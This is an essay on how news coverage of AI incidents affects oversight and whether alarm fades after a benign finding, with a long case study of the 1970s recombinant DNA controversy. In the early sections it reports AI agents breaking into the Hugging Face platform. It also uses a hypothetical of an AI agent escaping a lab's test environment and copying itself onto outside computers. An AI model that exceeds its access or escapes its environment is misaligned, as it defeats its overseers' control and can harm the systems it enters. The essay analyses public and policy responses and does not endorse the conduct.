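# How media coverage of AI incidents shapes oversight, and how alarm is corrected after a benign finding

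## AI incidents, benign findings and theories of how news affects oversight

An AI incident is an event in which an artificial intelligence system causes harm or does something its operators did not intend. Most people, including many lawmakers, learn of such incidents from the news, often before anyone has investigated. Scholars of communication, psychology, law and politics have studied for more than half a century how news coverage affects public concern and government action, mostly in election campaigns, nuclear power, chemical pollution and transport. Their theories give reason to expect that heavy coverage of an incident will raise concern and sometimes lead to new rules. The theories differ more on whether concern falls again, and whether any rules made in the meantime stay, after an investigation finds that the feared event did not happen or did little harm.

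### Incidents, findings and corrections

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm, or acts outside what its operators intended or authorised. The definition covers unintended and unauthorised actions because an AI system can alarm many people without hurting any of them. In *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, a paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), Perset and Aranda (2024) instead use "incident" only for events that lead, directly or indirectly, to actual harm: injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. They call an event that could plausibly lead to such harm, including a near miss, a "hazard". Experts and officials took more than 18 months to settle these terms, according to the OECD's *Name it to tame it*.

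The AI Incident Database, a public archive of AI failures, defines an incident more loosely than the OECD does. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) gives the database's definition as an "alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system is implicated. If a hospital's AI system is accused of deleting records and investigators find that it deleted none, the event stops being an incident under the OECD's definition but can remain one under the database's, because someone alleged harm.

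Oversight means outside control over a technology. It includes laws, agency rules, mandatory reporting, funding conditions, investigations, lawsuits and binding commitments, so anyone who counts only new statutes will miss much of what an incident sets off. A benign finding is a conclusion, after inquiry, that a feared event did not happen, was misdescribed, had an ordinary cause or did little harm. A correction is a published statement that an earlier report was wrong. A clarification adds missing context, and a retraction withdraws the report altogether. A benign finding may not lead to a correction, since an investigator may clear a system in a document that no newspaper mentions. A correction can also appear without a benign finding, as when a newspaper fixes a date in a story whose substance was right.

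### How an incident becomes public

News coverage of an incident depends on someone disclosing it, and the first stories can contain only what that source knew and chose to say. The laboratory that built the system usually knows most because it holds the logs, but it also chooses the timing and wording and has a reputation to protect. A victim, such as a company whose servers an AI agent has entered, sees the damage but often not the cause. An employee who leaks a document gives a reporter authentic material without its context. Testimony before a legislature or a court comes from a named person, sometimes under oath, but tends to come late. Outside evaluators, who test AI systems independently of the makers, may publish a detailed account, as METR did after OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026.

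Selection can begin before any journalist is involved. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) describes how the US Environmental Protection Agency handled ethylene dibromide, a soil and grain fumigant, in 1984. The public was anxious about chemicals in food and groundwater, and the agency concentrated on those two routes of exposure, although it knew leaded petrol was also releasing the substance into the air. Reporters and politicians therefore heard from the start about tainted food and water, but not about the air.

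Specialist teams investigate air accidents at length and publish their findings. Nobody does this routinely for AI incidents, so the public record consists largely of news reports. Richards and colleagues analysed 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database, documented in 4,743 reports, mainly from news and trade media. Only 48 incidents were tagged as having an official response, which could be just a direct acknowledgement by the system's developer or user. So most AI incidents have no official finding that could correct the first story.

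### Three kinds of benign finding, and the opposite

Suppose a newspaper reports that an AI agent escaped from a laboratory's test environment and copied itself to outside computers. Investigators may find that this was a false alarm in the strict sense, because the log entry that alarmed an employee came from a simulation and no copy ever existed. They may instead find that the newspaper misdescribed a real event, in which the agent copied files into a folder it had been instructed to use. Or they may find that the agent did escape, but for an ordinary reason such as a wrongly set permission, and did little harm.

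Calling all of these cases "overblown" obscures the different conclusions they support. After a false alarm, nobody needs to fix the AI system, though an editor may need to correct the reporting. A misdescribed event still happened and may deserve attention for other reasons. The wrongly set permission let one agent out without harm but could let the next one out with worse results, so a legislator could fully accept that finding and still want stricter rules.

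An inquiry can also find that an incident was worse than first reported. A laboratory may at first report that one agent was involved for a few minutes, and investigators may then find from the logs that dozens were involved over a week. Anyone who studied only the incidents that proved less serious than reported would underestimate how reliable early reporting is. Whether people believe a finding also depends on who reached it. Kasperson and colleagues note that people are much less likely to believe a press release from the nuclear industry than a statement from an independent scientist, and a laboratory that clears its own system is in the same position as the industry.

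### Attention and framing

According to agenda-setting, the simplest of the theories, readers judge a subject's importance by the space and prominence editors give it, so the subjects with the most coverage rise in the public's list of priorities. McCombs and Shaw published the first test in 1972, in *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media*. During the 1968 US presidential campaign, they interviewed 100 voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, who had not firmly decided how to vote, and asked them to name the key issues, whatever the candidates were saying. Over the same weeks, they coded the political news in the nine newspapers, magazines and broadcasts that supplied the town. The emphasis the news placed on the main issues correlated with the emphasis voters placed on them, at .967 for prominent news items and .979 for minor ones.

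McCombs and Shaw also checked whether voters were just following news about the candidate they leaned towards. Among the 45 voters who had a leaning, priorities matched the news as a whole better than the news about their own candidate in 18 of 24 comparisons. McCombs and Shaw wrote that the correlations did not prove agenda-setting. The study compared a whole town with a whole set of outlets on a handful of issues, and nobody had yet linked what one person read to what that same person thought.

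The effect is on how important readers consider AI, not on whether they approve of it. Someone who reads ten stories about runaway agents may come to rank AI higher among the country's problems and still think the technology is good. Officials will therefore find it harder to keep AI off the agenda, but the effect doesn't predict which rules they will write. Even a correction helps keep AI prominent, because a story reporting that an agent never escaped is still a story about AI agents. AI would fall in the ranking only if the total volume of coverage fell.

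Later researchers extended the idea from issues to the attributes of issues. Weaver, McCombs and Shaw (2004) acknowledge in *Agenda-Setting Research* that this brought it closer to the study of framing. Entman (1993), in *Framing*, defined framing as selecting some aspects of a perceived reality and making them more salient in a text, in a way that promotes a definition of the problem, a cause, a moral judgment or a remedy. For example, two stories about the escaped agent could both be true and still frame the same night differently. A story that dwells on the agent's cunning suggests a machine that nobody can control, and perhaps a halt to development. A story that dwells on the permission setting suggests careless engineers, for whom ordinary security rules would be enough.

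Entman's best-known illustration comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600, one with a certain result and the other a gamble. When they described the certain result as 200 people saved, 72 percent chose it. When they described the same result as 400 deaths, 22 percent did. Entman warns, however, that a frame researchers detect in a text may not influence an audience that already holds firm views.

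He argues that a frame narrows the range of remedies people consider. In the American debate before the 1991 Gulf War, he writes, the news presented two options, war soon or sanctions with war probably later. Negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait was outside that frame, so it got little publicity, gained few supporters and put no pressure on anyone in power. If the news settled on portraying AI as uncontrollable, lawmakers would probably debate pauses and licences and hear little about duller measures such as access controls.

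Entman's argument also implies that most corrections will be weak. He distinguishes scattering opposing facts through a story from challenging its dominant frame, and holds that inattentive readers need the rival interpretation to be equally salient. If a newspaper added at the end of an article that the agent had copied its files into a permitted folder, that would be a scattered fact. To displace the first interpretation, the newspaper would have to give similar prominence to another one, with its own cause and culprit.

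### Amplification and cascades

Kasperson and colleagues tried to explain why events that experts consider minor sometimes cause great alarm and expense. They compared information about a risk to a signal passing through amplifiers. Scientists, agencies, journalists, activists and circles of friends are "amplification stations" that receive the information, keep part of it, attach values to it and pass on a changed message. The alarm may grow with the volume of information, open dispute among experts, dramatic presentation, or words that call up frightening associations. Some experimental evidence supports the idea that risk is amplified in transmission. Jagiello and Hills (2018) cite a 2015 study by Moussaïd and colleagues in which people passed a message on a controversial topic along a chain, and the risk in it became amplified on the way.

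In the next stage, people interpret the message and act on it. Their actions have consequences well beyond the original damage, such as lost sales, lawsuits, more expensive insurance and changes in regulation. These can affect parties who had nothing to do with the event. When Switzerland recalled 200 tons of Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese because of bacterial contamination, rival French cheesemakers at first celebrated, but worldwide consumption of the cheese, from all producers, then fell by more than 25 percent. The equivalent for AI would be an incident at one laboratory that led to new duties for all the others.

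How far such ripples travel depends on what people think the event signifies, which Kasperson and colleagues call its signal value. A train wreck that kills many people may cause little wider disturbance because trains are familiar. A small accident at a nuclear reactor, or in a laboratory that works with recombinant DNA (genes spliced from different organisms), may cause a great deal if people conclude that the managers do not understand or control what they are running. AI agents are plainly more like the reactor than the train. The effect of a benign finding therefore depends on its kind. Learning that the alarm was false removes the signal, because no event occurred. But the signal may grow stronger if an agent is found to have got out through a wrongly set permission, even if it harmed nobody, because this confirms that the managers were not in control.

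In their 1988 paper, Kasperson and colleagues say it is unclear whether reassuring claims can counter frightening ones, and they repeat Alvin Weinberg's observation that it is much harder to "unscare" people than to scare them. They also expect disputes among experts to increase doubt, so a correction that other experts publicly contest could leave readers more worried than before.

The same stations can also weaken a signal, and Kasperson and colleagues list smoking and indoor radon among the serious hazards in which the public took little interest. They reject the distinction between a true risk that experts measure and a distorted one that society invents. In their view, some of the alarm after a small event corrects for what technical assessments leave out. A weakness of the framework is that it is so broad that almost any outcome fits it afterwards. They called it "fledgling" and left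 open whether it would ever predict particular responses. Nearly 25 years later, Kasperson (2012), in *The social amplification of risk and low-level radiation*, still called it a conceptual framework.

Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, propose a more precise mechanism by which alarm feeds on itself. People judge how likely something is by how easily an example comes to mind, a shortcut called the availability heuristic, and a striking event supplies the example. People who know little about the danger then take the apparent beliefs of others as evidence, while people with private doubts go along in public to win approval or avoid censure. Each new statement of concern makes the danger easier to call to mind, and so more believable, for the next person, and doubters meet fewer people who will admit to doubt. Kuran and Sunstein imagine a sceptical resident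 of Love Canal, the neighbourhood near Niagara Falls where buried chemical waste became national news in 1978. She at first shares her misgivings with neighbours, but these conversations dry up and she eventually wonders what she has missed.

Kuran and Sunstein call people who start such processes on purpose "availability entrepreneurs" and find them in companies as well as in environmental groups. In one common pattern, a group gives information to members of Congress, who hold hearings where the group testifies. Journalists report the testimony and receive leaks. The resulting laws give the group new occasions for publicity.

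An availability cascade stops when people no longer gain by changing what they say in public. By then a law may be in place, and Kuran and Sunstein argue that both the belief and the law can survive the discovery that the original evidence was wrong. Someone who learns that the alarm was groundless has little reason to say so, because speaking up would make her unpopular and would achieve nothing unless many others spoke up too. By their account, Love Canal still stood for corporate greed and endangered families two decades after scientists had found the health hazards "essentially unfounded". But they also say that a small shock can expose hidden doubts and bring down the whole consensus. The theory is hard to refute because it allows a correction to have almost no effect or to overturn the consensus, and Kuran and Sunstein admit that the small events that decide the outcome cannot always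 be identified, even afterwards.

Kuran and Sunstein's account of cascades is also difficult to use as a guide to AI because their main cases are ones they had already judged to be costly scares about minor risks. Those cases can illustrate how a cascade misleads, but they cannot be used to estimate how often that happens. Kuran and Sunstein do grant that cascades can overcome apathy about real dangers, and that the same process can silence people who warn of them.

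### Events and cycles

Unlike these audience-based theories, research on focusing events starts with the policy process. The political scientist Thomas Birkland developed the idea in the 1990s, building on John Kingdon's view that problems, proposed solutions and political conditions develop separately and that policy changes when they come together. A focusing event is sudden, rare and harmful. According to *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process*, it can reveal present harms and possible future ones, mobilise groups around the policy failures behind them, and open a "window of opportunity" for change. It may also do none of this, because the effects of such events vary over time and between policy areas.

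If these theories apply to AI, concern should rise abruptly after an incident, mainly among groups that already had a stake, and a new rule is most likely where someone already has a draft ready. The effect of a correction depends on its timing. A benign finding that arrives during the hearings deprives a bill's advocates of an argument, but if it arrives six months after the vote, undoing the law would require a repeal, which needs its own policy window. Some benign findings would leave the window open even if they arrived in time, because an event can draw attention to what could happen, and an agent that escaped without doing harm still does that.

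Lupo (2023), in *Risky Artificial Intelligence*, describes a history of high-tech regulation marked by incidents and expects AI to follow the same path. He explains this partly by social amplification and the intensity of media coverage, but mostly by learning. Complex technologies have weak points that nobody finds until something breaks, and an accident can expose workings that a company had kept as trade secrets. In aviation, accident analysis shaped both rules and training. In the United States, some 50,000 road deaths a year by 1966 helped shift regulators' focus from preventing crashes to making cars in which people could survive them. The road example doesn't fit the idea of a focusing event well, because the deaths accumulated over a long period rather than on a single day. If incidents lead to rules through learning, good regulators should also learn from a benign finding and revise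 their rules in light of it.

The economist Anthony Downs doubted that public alarm closely follows conditions in the world. *Up and Down with Ecology* (Downs, 1972) argues that most American "crises" rise and fall because of a regular cycle of growing interest and then boredom. For some time, only specialists care about a problem. Then some event alerts and alarms the public, and people become enthusiastic about solving the problem quickly. Once they realise what a solution would cost, interest gradually declines, and the issue enters a long stage of low and occasional attention.

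Under Downs's cycle, concern about an AI incident would fall even without a correction, which complicates any study of corrections. If a poll shows less worry two months after an incident, and a benign finding came out in between, the finding may not have caused the drop. But Downs thought that the agencies and programmes people create during the enthusiastic stage usually outlive it, so a short burst of attention could produce lasting rules. The correction would tend to appear after the audience had lost interest.

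### Observations that would separate the theories

Under several of these theories, we would expect rules to persist after attention falls, so persistence alone does little to show which theory is right. People's beliefs at that point are more informative. Under Downs's cycle, people have grown bored, and few would name AI escapes as a pressing problem unprompted. In an availability cascade, the mistaken belief survives along with the rule, even among people too young to remember the event. If agenda-setting were the only process at work, AI's rank in the polls would rise and fall with the number of news stories, whatever their content.

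An experiment could separate the effects of agenda-setting and framing by holding the amount of coverage constant and changing only the emphasis. If readers of a story about a cunning agent want different remedies from readers of a story about a careless engineer, framing has an effect that the amount of coverage can't explain. A second experiment could give some readers a bare correction and others a correction with a full alternative explanation of the cause. Entman's argument implies that the correction with the alternative explanation would be clearly more effective.

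Kuran and Sunstein's theory implies that if fear of disapproval holds the consensus together, people should express more doubt in anonymous questionnaires than in speeches, hearings or signed articles. If they don't, social pressure is an unlikely explanation for the consensus, though people may still have learned from one another. Evidence of social amplification would be costs and duties that fall on companies with no part in the incident, or on related technologies. For focusing events, the legislative record can show whether a bill that passed after an incident existed before it, who revived it, and whether its sponsors cited the event. If signal value matters, officials should drop their plans more readily after a false alarm than after a harmless escape.

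### Whether coverage leads or follows

The main objection to treating news coverage as a cause of oversight is that the two may rise together for other reasons. A serious incident gives journalists something to report and lawmakers a reason to act, so coverage and oversight would both increase even if lawmakers ignored the news. Officials may also act first, by announcing an inquiry or a bill that reporters then cover.

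McCombs and Shaw considered two other explanations for the match between news coverage and voters' priorities. The first was that voters and journalists were both responding to the same events. They answered that few voters can observe a national campaign for themselves, and that even what people hear from friends comes mostly from the news. The second was that editors were serving their readers' interests. They answered that editors and readers generally differ on what makes news, and that none of the nine outlets originated in Chapel Hill, where the voters lived. These answers are good for voters but weaker for lawmakers, who have staff, briefings and telephone calls from the companies concerned. McCombs and Shaw also note that the emphasis of the news reflected, to a considerable degree, the emphasis of the candidates. Entman goes further and treats the frame in a news story as evidence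 of which powerful people won the contest to define the issue.

Researchers have several ways to separate the directions of influence among coverage, public opinion and official action, but none is complete. They can put coverage, polls and official acts in order by week or by day to see which moves first, though a lawmaker who expects a scandal may act before the headlines appear. They can randomly assign people to read different stories, which establishes what caused a change in the readers but not whether any legislature would have responded. They can also compare what officials did after incidents of similar gravity that got very different amounts of coverage, perhaps because a war or an election crowded one of them out. This comes closer to showing whether coverage affects official action. Process tracing, which reconstructs a single case step by step from drafts, hearings and correspondence,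 can show whether a given story played any part in a decision.

Lupo points out, as do Richards and colleagues, that the public databases of AI incidents take their cases from media reports. Incidents that no journalist covered are mostly absent, so a researcher who uses only these databases cannot compare covered incidents with uncovered ones. Richards and colleagues accept that sampling bias rules out general statistics, and they compare similar incidents that did and did not draw an official response.

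False alarms make it easier to separate the effects of an event from the effects of reports about it. If the feared event never happened, officials must have responded to reports, warnings or their own expectations. Such cases still don't show whether a journalist or an official raised the alarm first.

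## The recombinant DNA debate, 1973 to 1982

In 1973 and 1974, American biologists warned that recombinant DNA technology, a new way of joining genes, might create dangerous germs, and they stopped some of their own experiments. Newspapers, a city council and the US Congress then took up the warning. The feared germs never appeared, and by about 1982 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal agency that funded most of the research, had lifted most of its rules. Because there was never an accident, everyone who acted was responding to warnings and reports, and enough records survive to study who influenced whom.

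### What the biologists feared

Researchers make recombinant DNA by joining genes from different organisms. In 1972 a doctoral student in Herbert Boyer's laboratory in San Francisco isolated an enzyme that cuts DNA and leaves "sticky" ends, so any two pieces cut with it can join. Boyer and Stanley Cohen of Stanford used the enzyme to splice genes for antibiotic resistance into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria can pass to one another. They put the plasmid into *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that copies the added genes each time it divides.

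*E. coli*, the standard laboratory bacterium, also lives in the human gut. Biologists therefore worried that a harmless strain might pick up a gene for antibiotic resistance, a toxin or cancer, escape on a researcher's hands and spread. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* explains that they also doubted their own precautions because many of the researchers were biochemists, who thought of viruses as chemical reagents and had never learned a microbiologist's safety habits.

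The worry began with an experiment that Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, proposed in 1971. He planned to join bacterial genes to SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, and one of his students hoped to copy the virus's genes in bacteria. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, telephoned Berg to object to putting tumour genes into bacteria that grow in the human gut. Berg consulted other colleagues and postponed putting the virus's genes into bacteria. Fredrickson (1991) tells this story in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, using interviews and archives, but he was not a neutral historian because he had directed the NIH during most of the controversy.

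SV40 was already notorious because it had contaminated some early polio vaccine. In January 1973 about 100 scientists met in California, without reporters, to review what was known about such viruses. They found no evidence that these viruses caused cancer in people, and nothing unusual in the cancer rates of several million vaccine recipients. The findings were reassuring and came before any public alarm, but they applied to viruses as they occur in nature, and nobody could say what a virus's genes would do inside a gut bacterium.

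### The moratorium and Asilomar

In June 1973, at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, an informal yearly meeting in New Hampshire, Boyer told his colleagues what the enzyme could do. Two of them asked for a discussion of the hazards. The next morning, the participants who were still there voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences for a committee and to publish their request. *Science* published it that September.

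The Academy turned to Berg, who met with six colleagues for a day in April 1974. At a press conference in July, they asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new antibiotic resistance or new toxins, and linking the DNA of tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or to other viral DNA. They also asked the NIH to set up an advisory committee and called for an international meeting. Nobody had the power to enforce the moratorium, and many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine everybody observed it.

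The meeting took place from 24 to 27 February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast. Berg chose the roughly 150 scientists who attended, about 90 of them American. Sixteen journalists also attended, after agreeing to file nothing until the end. Working groups had sorted possible experiments by risk, but they had few data and wanted to restrict the experiments most likely to supply more. Ephraim Anderson and a British colleague presented evidence that K-12, the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli*, was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria. According to Fredrickson, the debate moved too fast for anyone to think such evidence through.

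On the third evening a panel of lawyers said that a laboratory worker's illness could lead to negligence suits, compensation claims and perhaps control by the Department of Labor. Fredrickson thinks this hardened the scientists' resolve to reach their own agreement before they left. The organisers wrote through the night and put a statement to the vote just before lunch. Four or five people voted against it, including James Watson, a co-discoverer of DNA's structure, who had signed the call for a moratorium seven months earlier.

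The statement replaced the moratorium with graded precautions. One of them, which the British biologist Sydney Brenner had championed, was to use bacteria too disabled to survive outside the laboratory. The next day the NIH's new advisory committee adopted the statement as interim rules for government-funded research.

In June 1976 the NIH replaced these with detailed guidelines that assigned each type of experiment a level of physical containment and a level of biological containment. P1 required ordinary good laboratory practice, and P2 added a few precautions, such as avoiding fine sprays. A P3 laboratory kept its air pressure below that of the surrounding building so that air flowed inward. P4 required airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on leaving, as for the most dangerous known germs. On the biological scale, EK1 allowed ordinary K-12. EK2 required a strain so weak that only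 about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory, and EK3 required researchers to confirm this by feeding the strain to animals. The NIH had no power to prosecute anyone, but it could withhold grants.

### Who raised the alarm

The order of events leaves little doubt that scientists started the debate. Hardy, in *Decoding the Great Recombinant DNA Debate*, credits the molecular biologists who led the research with starting it and writes that the public joined within a year. The 1973 letter drew almost no attention outside science. Peterson (1996), in *Biotechnology in the Public Eye, 1973-1994*, searched a periodicals index for articles on genetic research in *Time*, *Newsweek* and *U.S. News & World Report* and found only one from 1974, which *Time* published at the end of July, after Berg's press conference.

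Accounts of the coverage of Asilomar disagree. *Time*'s *Doomsday*, part of a long April 1977 article, says that newspapers that had paid little attention to the subject ran "scare headlines" and made exaggerated prophecies as soon as the meeting ended. Senator Edward Kennedy held hearings two months after the meeting. Fredrickson, by contrast, describes the reporters' work as "generally laudatory, respectful". Rae Goodell, who taught science writing at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), also disagreed with *Time*, writing in the *Columbia Journalism Review* (1980) that the professional science writers produced very fine accounts, most of them much alike, and tended to assume that the researchers had the safety problem under control. She named *Rolling Stone*'s reporter as an exception.

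Both could be partly right, because editors, not reporters, usually write headlines, and papers that sent nobody to Asilomar may have printed cruder coverage. But *Time*'s passage names no newspaper and quotes no headline. The alarming headlines that Goodell quotes came later. The *New York Times Magazine* ran "New Strains of Life – or Death" in August 1976, and *U.S. News* ran "Blessing or Curse?" the following spring. Peterson found no 1975 article on the subject in *Time* itself. The passage may describe the mood of 1976 and 1977 but date it two years too early.

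The disagreement affects what the case can show about oversight. In *Time*'s account, fearful newspaper coverage came before Kennedy's hearings and may have prompted them. In Goodell's, the press generally waited until Kennedy, and then a handful of scientist-critics, had said that researchers could not regulate themselves. Reporters then began to set outspoken supporters against outspoken opponents. Named articles support her account, which also fits better with the small amount of early coverage. It also matches McCombs and Shaw's observation that election reporters' emphasis largely followed that of the people they covered.

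Reporters who follow scientists also adopt their idea of what the problem is. Scientists tended to treat recombinant DNA as a question of immediate health risk, and Goodell wrote that most news stories did too. Articles on the ethics of altering genes were rare, and some came about because scholars had held conferences on the subject. In Entman's terms, the scientists had supplied the frame, which allowed for stronger containment as a remedy but hardly for the question of who should decide.

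### Cambridge and Ann Arbor

In Cambridge, Massachusetts, press criticism came before the city council's hearings. On 8 June 1976 the *Boston Phoenix*, an alternative weekly, published an article objecting that Harvard was making decisions about recombinant DNA without the public. Within weeks the council, under Mayor Alfred Vellucci, was holding crowded hearings on Harvard's plan for a P3 laboratory. Teaching materials from the National Library of Medicine describe experts disagreeing openly there. According to social amplification theory, such disputes should increase public doubt, and the council did ask for a pause in the riskier work.

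The Cambridge City Council then handed the question to a review board of residents, none of whom was a molecular biologist. The board heard both sides over several months and recommended in January 1977 that the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines with some added safeguards. The council passed this as an ordinance in February. In April, *U.S. News*, as quoted by Peterson, reported that Cambridge was allowing the work under tougher rules than the NIH's. The National Library of Medicine's history says that no federal, state or local proposal became law, which does not account for the Cambridge ordinance.

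The University of Michigan in Ann Arbor also decided in the spring of 1976 to allow certain recombinant DNA experiments, after what Goodell calls a tumultuous argument. But the journalism professor Charles Eisendrath found very little local coverage. Reporters told him that the university's information office had not alerted them and that no critic had proper credentials. Cambridge, which faced a similar decision that season and had a campaigning newspaper, passed an ordinance.

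Coverage explains only part of that difference. Cambridge also had two famous universities and well-organised dissident scientists, who would have found an audience somewhere. The local press probably affected how soon the council took up the question, but it had much less influence on the answer, since the residents who studied the evidence longest ended up close to the NIH's position.

By 1977 many other towns were debating the research. *Dealing With Experts*, published that year by the radical scientists' group Science for the People, noted that molecular biology had reached local front pages for the first time. The argument was also spreading abroad. Eklöf's *Debatten i debatten* describes the Swedish debate as the country's first media controversy over genetic engineering. It covers 1977 to 1981, when American newspapers were losing interest.

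### Bills in Congress, and new evidence

Members of Congress introduced at least 16 bills on recombinant DNA in 1977 and held 25 hearings and drafting sessions, with nearly 100 witnesses. At first scientists seemed resigned to a law, which would at least replace a patchwork of local regulations. By the middle of the year they had read the bills, some of which were harsh. According to Goodell, leading researchers organised a lobby for milder legislation, and it was so effective that Congress passed no recombinant DNA law.

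The lobby relied heavily on two pieces of evidence. The first came from a meeting at Falmouth, on Cape Cod, in June 1977, where specialists considered whether K-12 could be turned into a germ that spreads disease. The official summary, which lobbyists soon passed to key members of Congress, said the strains in common use were too weak for that. The second was an experiment from Cohen's laboratory at Stanford. The lobbyists took it as proof that bacteria were already exchanging genes in nature in the same way as in recombinant DNA experiments, and they publicised it months before it was published.

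The *Boston Globe* and the *New York Times* reported the Falmouth meeting differently. Robert Cooke of the *Globe*, who attended, wrote on 22 June that the participants wanted more testing. A month later, the *Times* ran the headline "No Sci-Fi Nightmare, After All" and reported that the danger of an epidemic was "largely nonexistent". The reports are compatible, since a group can dismiss the risk of an epidemic and still want more tests, but only the *Times*'s would have helped a senator who wanted a reason to drop a bill.

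Kennedy dropped his bill in September 1977, citing Cohen's data and the "high emotions" of the scientists who opposed it. *Science News* remarked that the data had given him a graceful way to retreat, though some scientists found them far from definitive. Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama, a leading researcher in the field, later attacked the way Cohen's paper had been used as "political science". Weaker bills failed in 1978. Some members of Congress told Goodell that they had given up because they couldn't get a law passed, not because they thought it unnecessary.

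The Falmouth conclusion reached Congress during the legislative fight, when a benign finding has its best chance of stopping a rule. It evidently helped, but how much is hard to say, because the same people presented the finding and lobbied Congress at the same time. Without a lobby, a similar finding might have gone unread, as Anderson's evidence largely did at Asilomar.

Good news could also draw more coverage than calls for regulation. In November 1977 Berg and Philip Handler, the president of the National Academy of Sciences, told a Senate hearing that researchers had made bacteria produce the brain hormone somatostatin. They did not mention that a company, Genentech, was involved. Much of the other testimony that day stressed the need for regulation, but the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the two main wire services all built their stories around the hormone. Judith Randal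 of the *New York Daily News* was unusual in leading with continuing worries about safety.

### Testing the danger directly

The Falmouth meeting had dealt with bacteria and left the question of viruses unresolved. In January 1978, virologists met at Ascot, England, and concluded that putting a virus's genes into K-12 was no more dangerous than handling the virus itself. Like the Falmouth participants, they reasoned mostly from what biologists already knew.

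Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin, virologists at the NIH, ran the most direct experiment. They chose polyoma, a virus that infects mice so readily that even a small escape would be detectable. In a maximum-security laboratory, they spliced its DNA into weakened *E. coli*, then fed the living bacteria to some mice and injected them into others. If virus had come out of the bacteria and multiplied, the mice would have made antibodies against it. Rowe, Martin and their colleagues reported in 1979 that the living bacteria did not infect the mice. Some of the spliced DNA caused infection when they injected it without the bacteria, though far less readily than the virus itself.

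The result answered Pollack's original objection about as directly as an experiment could, but only for one virus and one species of bacterium. It did not cover toxins, or factories growing bacteria by the thousand litres. It also came too late to influence Congress, since Kennedy had withdrawn his bill more than a year earlier.

The precautions partly caused the delay. In the preface to his memoir, Fredrickson writes that the Asilomar rules "paradoxically hobbled determination of the actual risks". Anyone who wanted to show that a class of experiments was safe first needed a laboratory secure enough for dangerous experiments, and few such laboratories existed.

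Experience eventually settled the question for most biologists. Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, report that millions of experiments over twenty years had produced no documented hazard to public health. They also say that the people who had seen no risk at all were right. In 1978, it was fair to argue that researchers' precautions might explain the clean record. That argument was weak by 1995, because most of these experiments had been free of special regulation for years and schools were running some of them in class.

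### What the counts of articles show

Goodell supported her account with quoted articles but did not describe a sample, so she may have chosen articles that fit it. Nancy Pfund and Laura Hofstadter, at Stanford's medical school, did a quantitative study of seven large newspapers, ten magazines and six science or medical periodicals from 1976 to early 1980. Until mid-1977, reports on the industry regularly quoted dissenting scientists and members of the public. By the end of that year such quotations had become rare, and company spokesmen later became the main sources. Peterson points out that Pfund and Hofstadter did not examine every publication for every year, and that their magazines included business titles, which may have exaggerated the shift towards industry.

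In her own count, which is narrower and more regular, Peterson found 117 articles in the three news magazines from 1974 to 1994. None appeared in 1978, the year after the bills stalled. The highest annual total was 15, in 1980, when the Supreme Court ruled that living things made in a laboratory could be patented and companies were announcing new drugs.

Nisbet and Lewenstein (2002), in *Biotechnology and the American Media*, coded biotechnology coverage in the *New York Times* and *Newsweek* from 1970 to 1999. Attention rose and fell with major scientific announcements, and the coverage was overwhelmingly positive until the cloning debate of the late 1990s. This fits poorly with memories of the 1970s as a decade of scare stories, although a thirty-year average could hide a few years of anxious coverage. Eyck (2005), in *The media and public opinion*, reads their work as showing that coverage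 both reflected and influenced policy decisions.

In these counts, the alarm ended without anything like a correction. Editors stopped running the story, and when they returned to it, they covered medicine and money. Goodell quotes a March 1980 magazine article that gave the safety debate two sentences and said most of the fears had died down. Entman's theory would predict that a rival interpretation with its own heroes and promises would do more to end the alarm than scattered facts about K-12. Downs would point to boredom, and Goodell reports that science writers were tired of the repetitive battle in Congress. The counts cannot separate these explanations, because the new evidence, the boredom and the new industry all appeared within about two years.

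Social pressure may also have quieted critics. In January 1978 an editorial in *Science* warned that a researcher who gave Congress a pretext for restrictive legislation could expect the ill will of colleagues. The next month Representative Richard Ottinger, who followed the issue on a House subcommittee, complained of a "vilification" of critics. Kuran and Sunstein describe people hiding their doubts while an alarm is growing, but here the pressure seems to have fallen on those who were still alarmed. Their silence is therefore poor evidence that the new findings had convinced them.

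### From finding to relaxed rule

Unusually, officials undid much of what the alarm had produced, but they did so slowly. Kennedy withdrew his bill three months after Falmouth, but the NIH did not substantially relax its rules until the end of 1978, eighteen months after that meeting and almost four years after Anderson had spoken at Asilomar. It then relaxed them rapidly in the early 1980s. LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served three terms on the NIH's advisory committee, wrote in the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that by about 1982 the committee had essentially finished the task foreseen for it at Asilomar, and that the little oversight that remained had passed to local institutions.

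Walters blames the delay on how the NIH wrote the 1976 guidelines. They allowed for amendment but set no clear procedure for it, so a proposal to loosen a rule could look like an attempt to break one. An activist cabinet secretary and a Congress that seemed ready to create a new regulator slowed things further. Maxine Singer, who had helped start the debate as a chair of the Gordon Conference, was complaining by early 1979 that the committee was turning into a "ponderous" agency. Sixteen years later, she and Berg praised the guidelines because they had "allowed for timely relaxation", but her 1979 complaint is better evidence of how the process felt at the time.

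The people who had raised the alarm were among the first to withdraw it, which probably explains why the rules did not last in the way Kuran and Sunstein would expect. By 1980 some of the organisers of Asilomar wanted to make the guidelines voluntary and abolish the committee. They lost nothing by changing their minds, since the restrictions applied to their own laboratories. Kennedy changed his mind too, at least in public. Others were not persuaded. Senator Adlai Stevenson introduced another bill in 1980, without success, and that year members of the advisory committee expressed serious concern about how the guidelines would work in industry.

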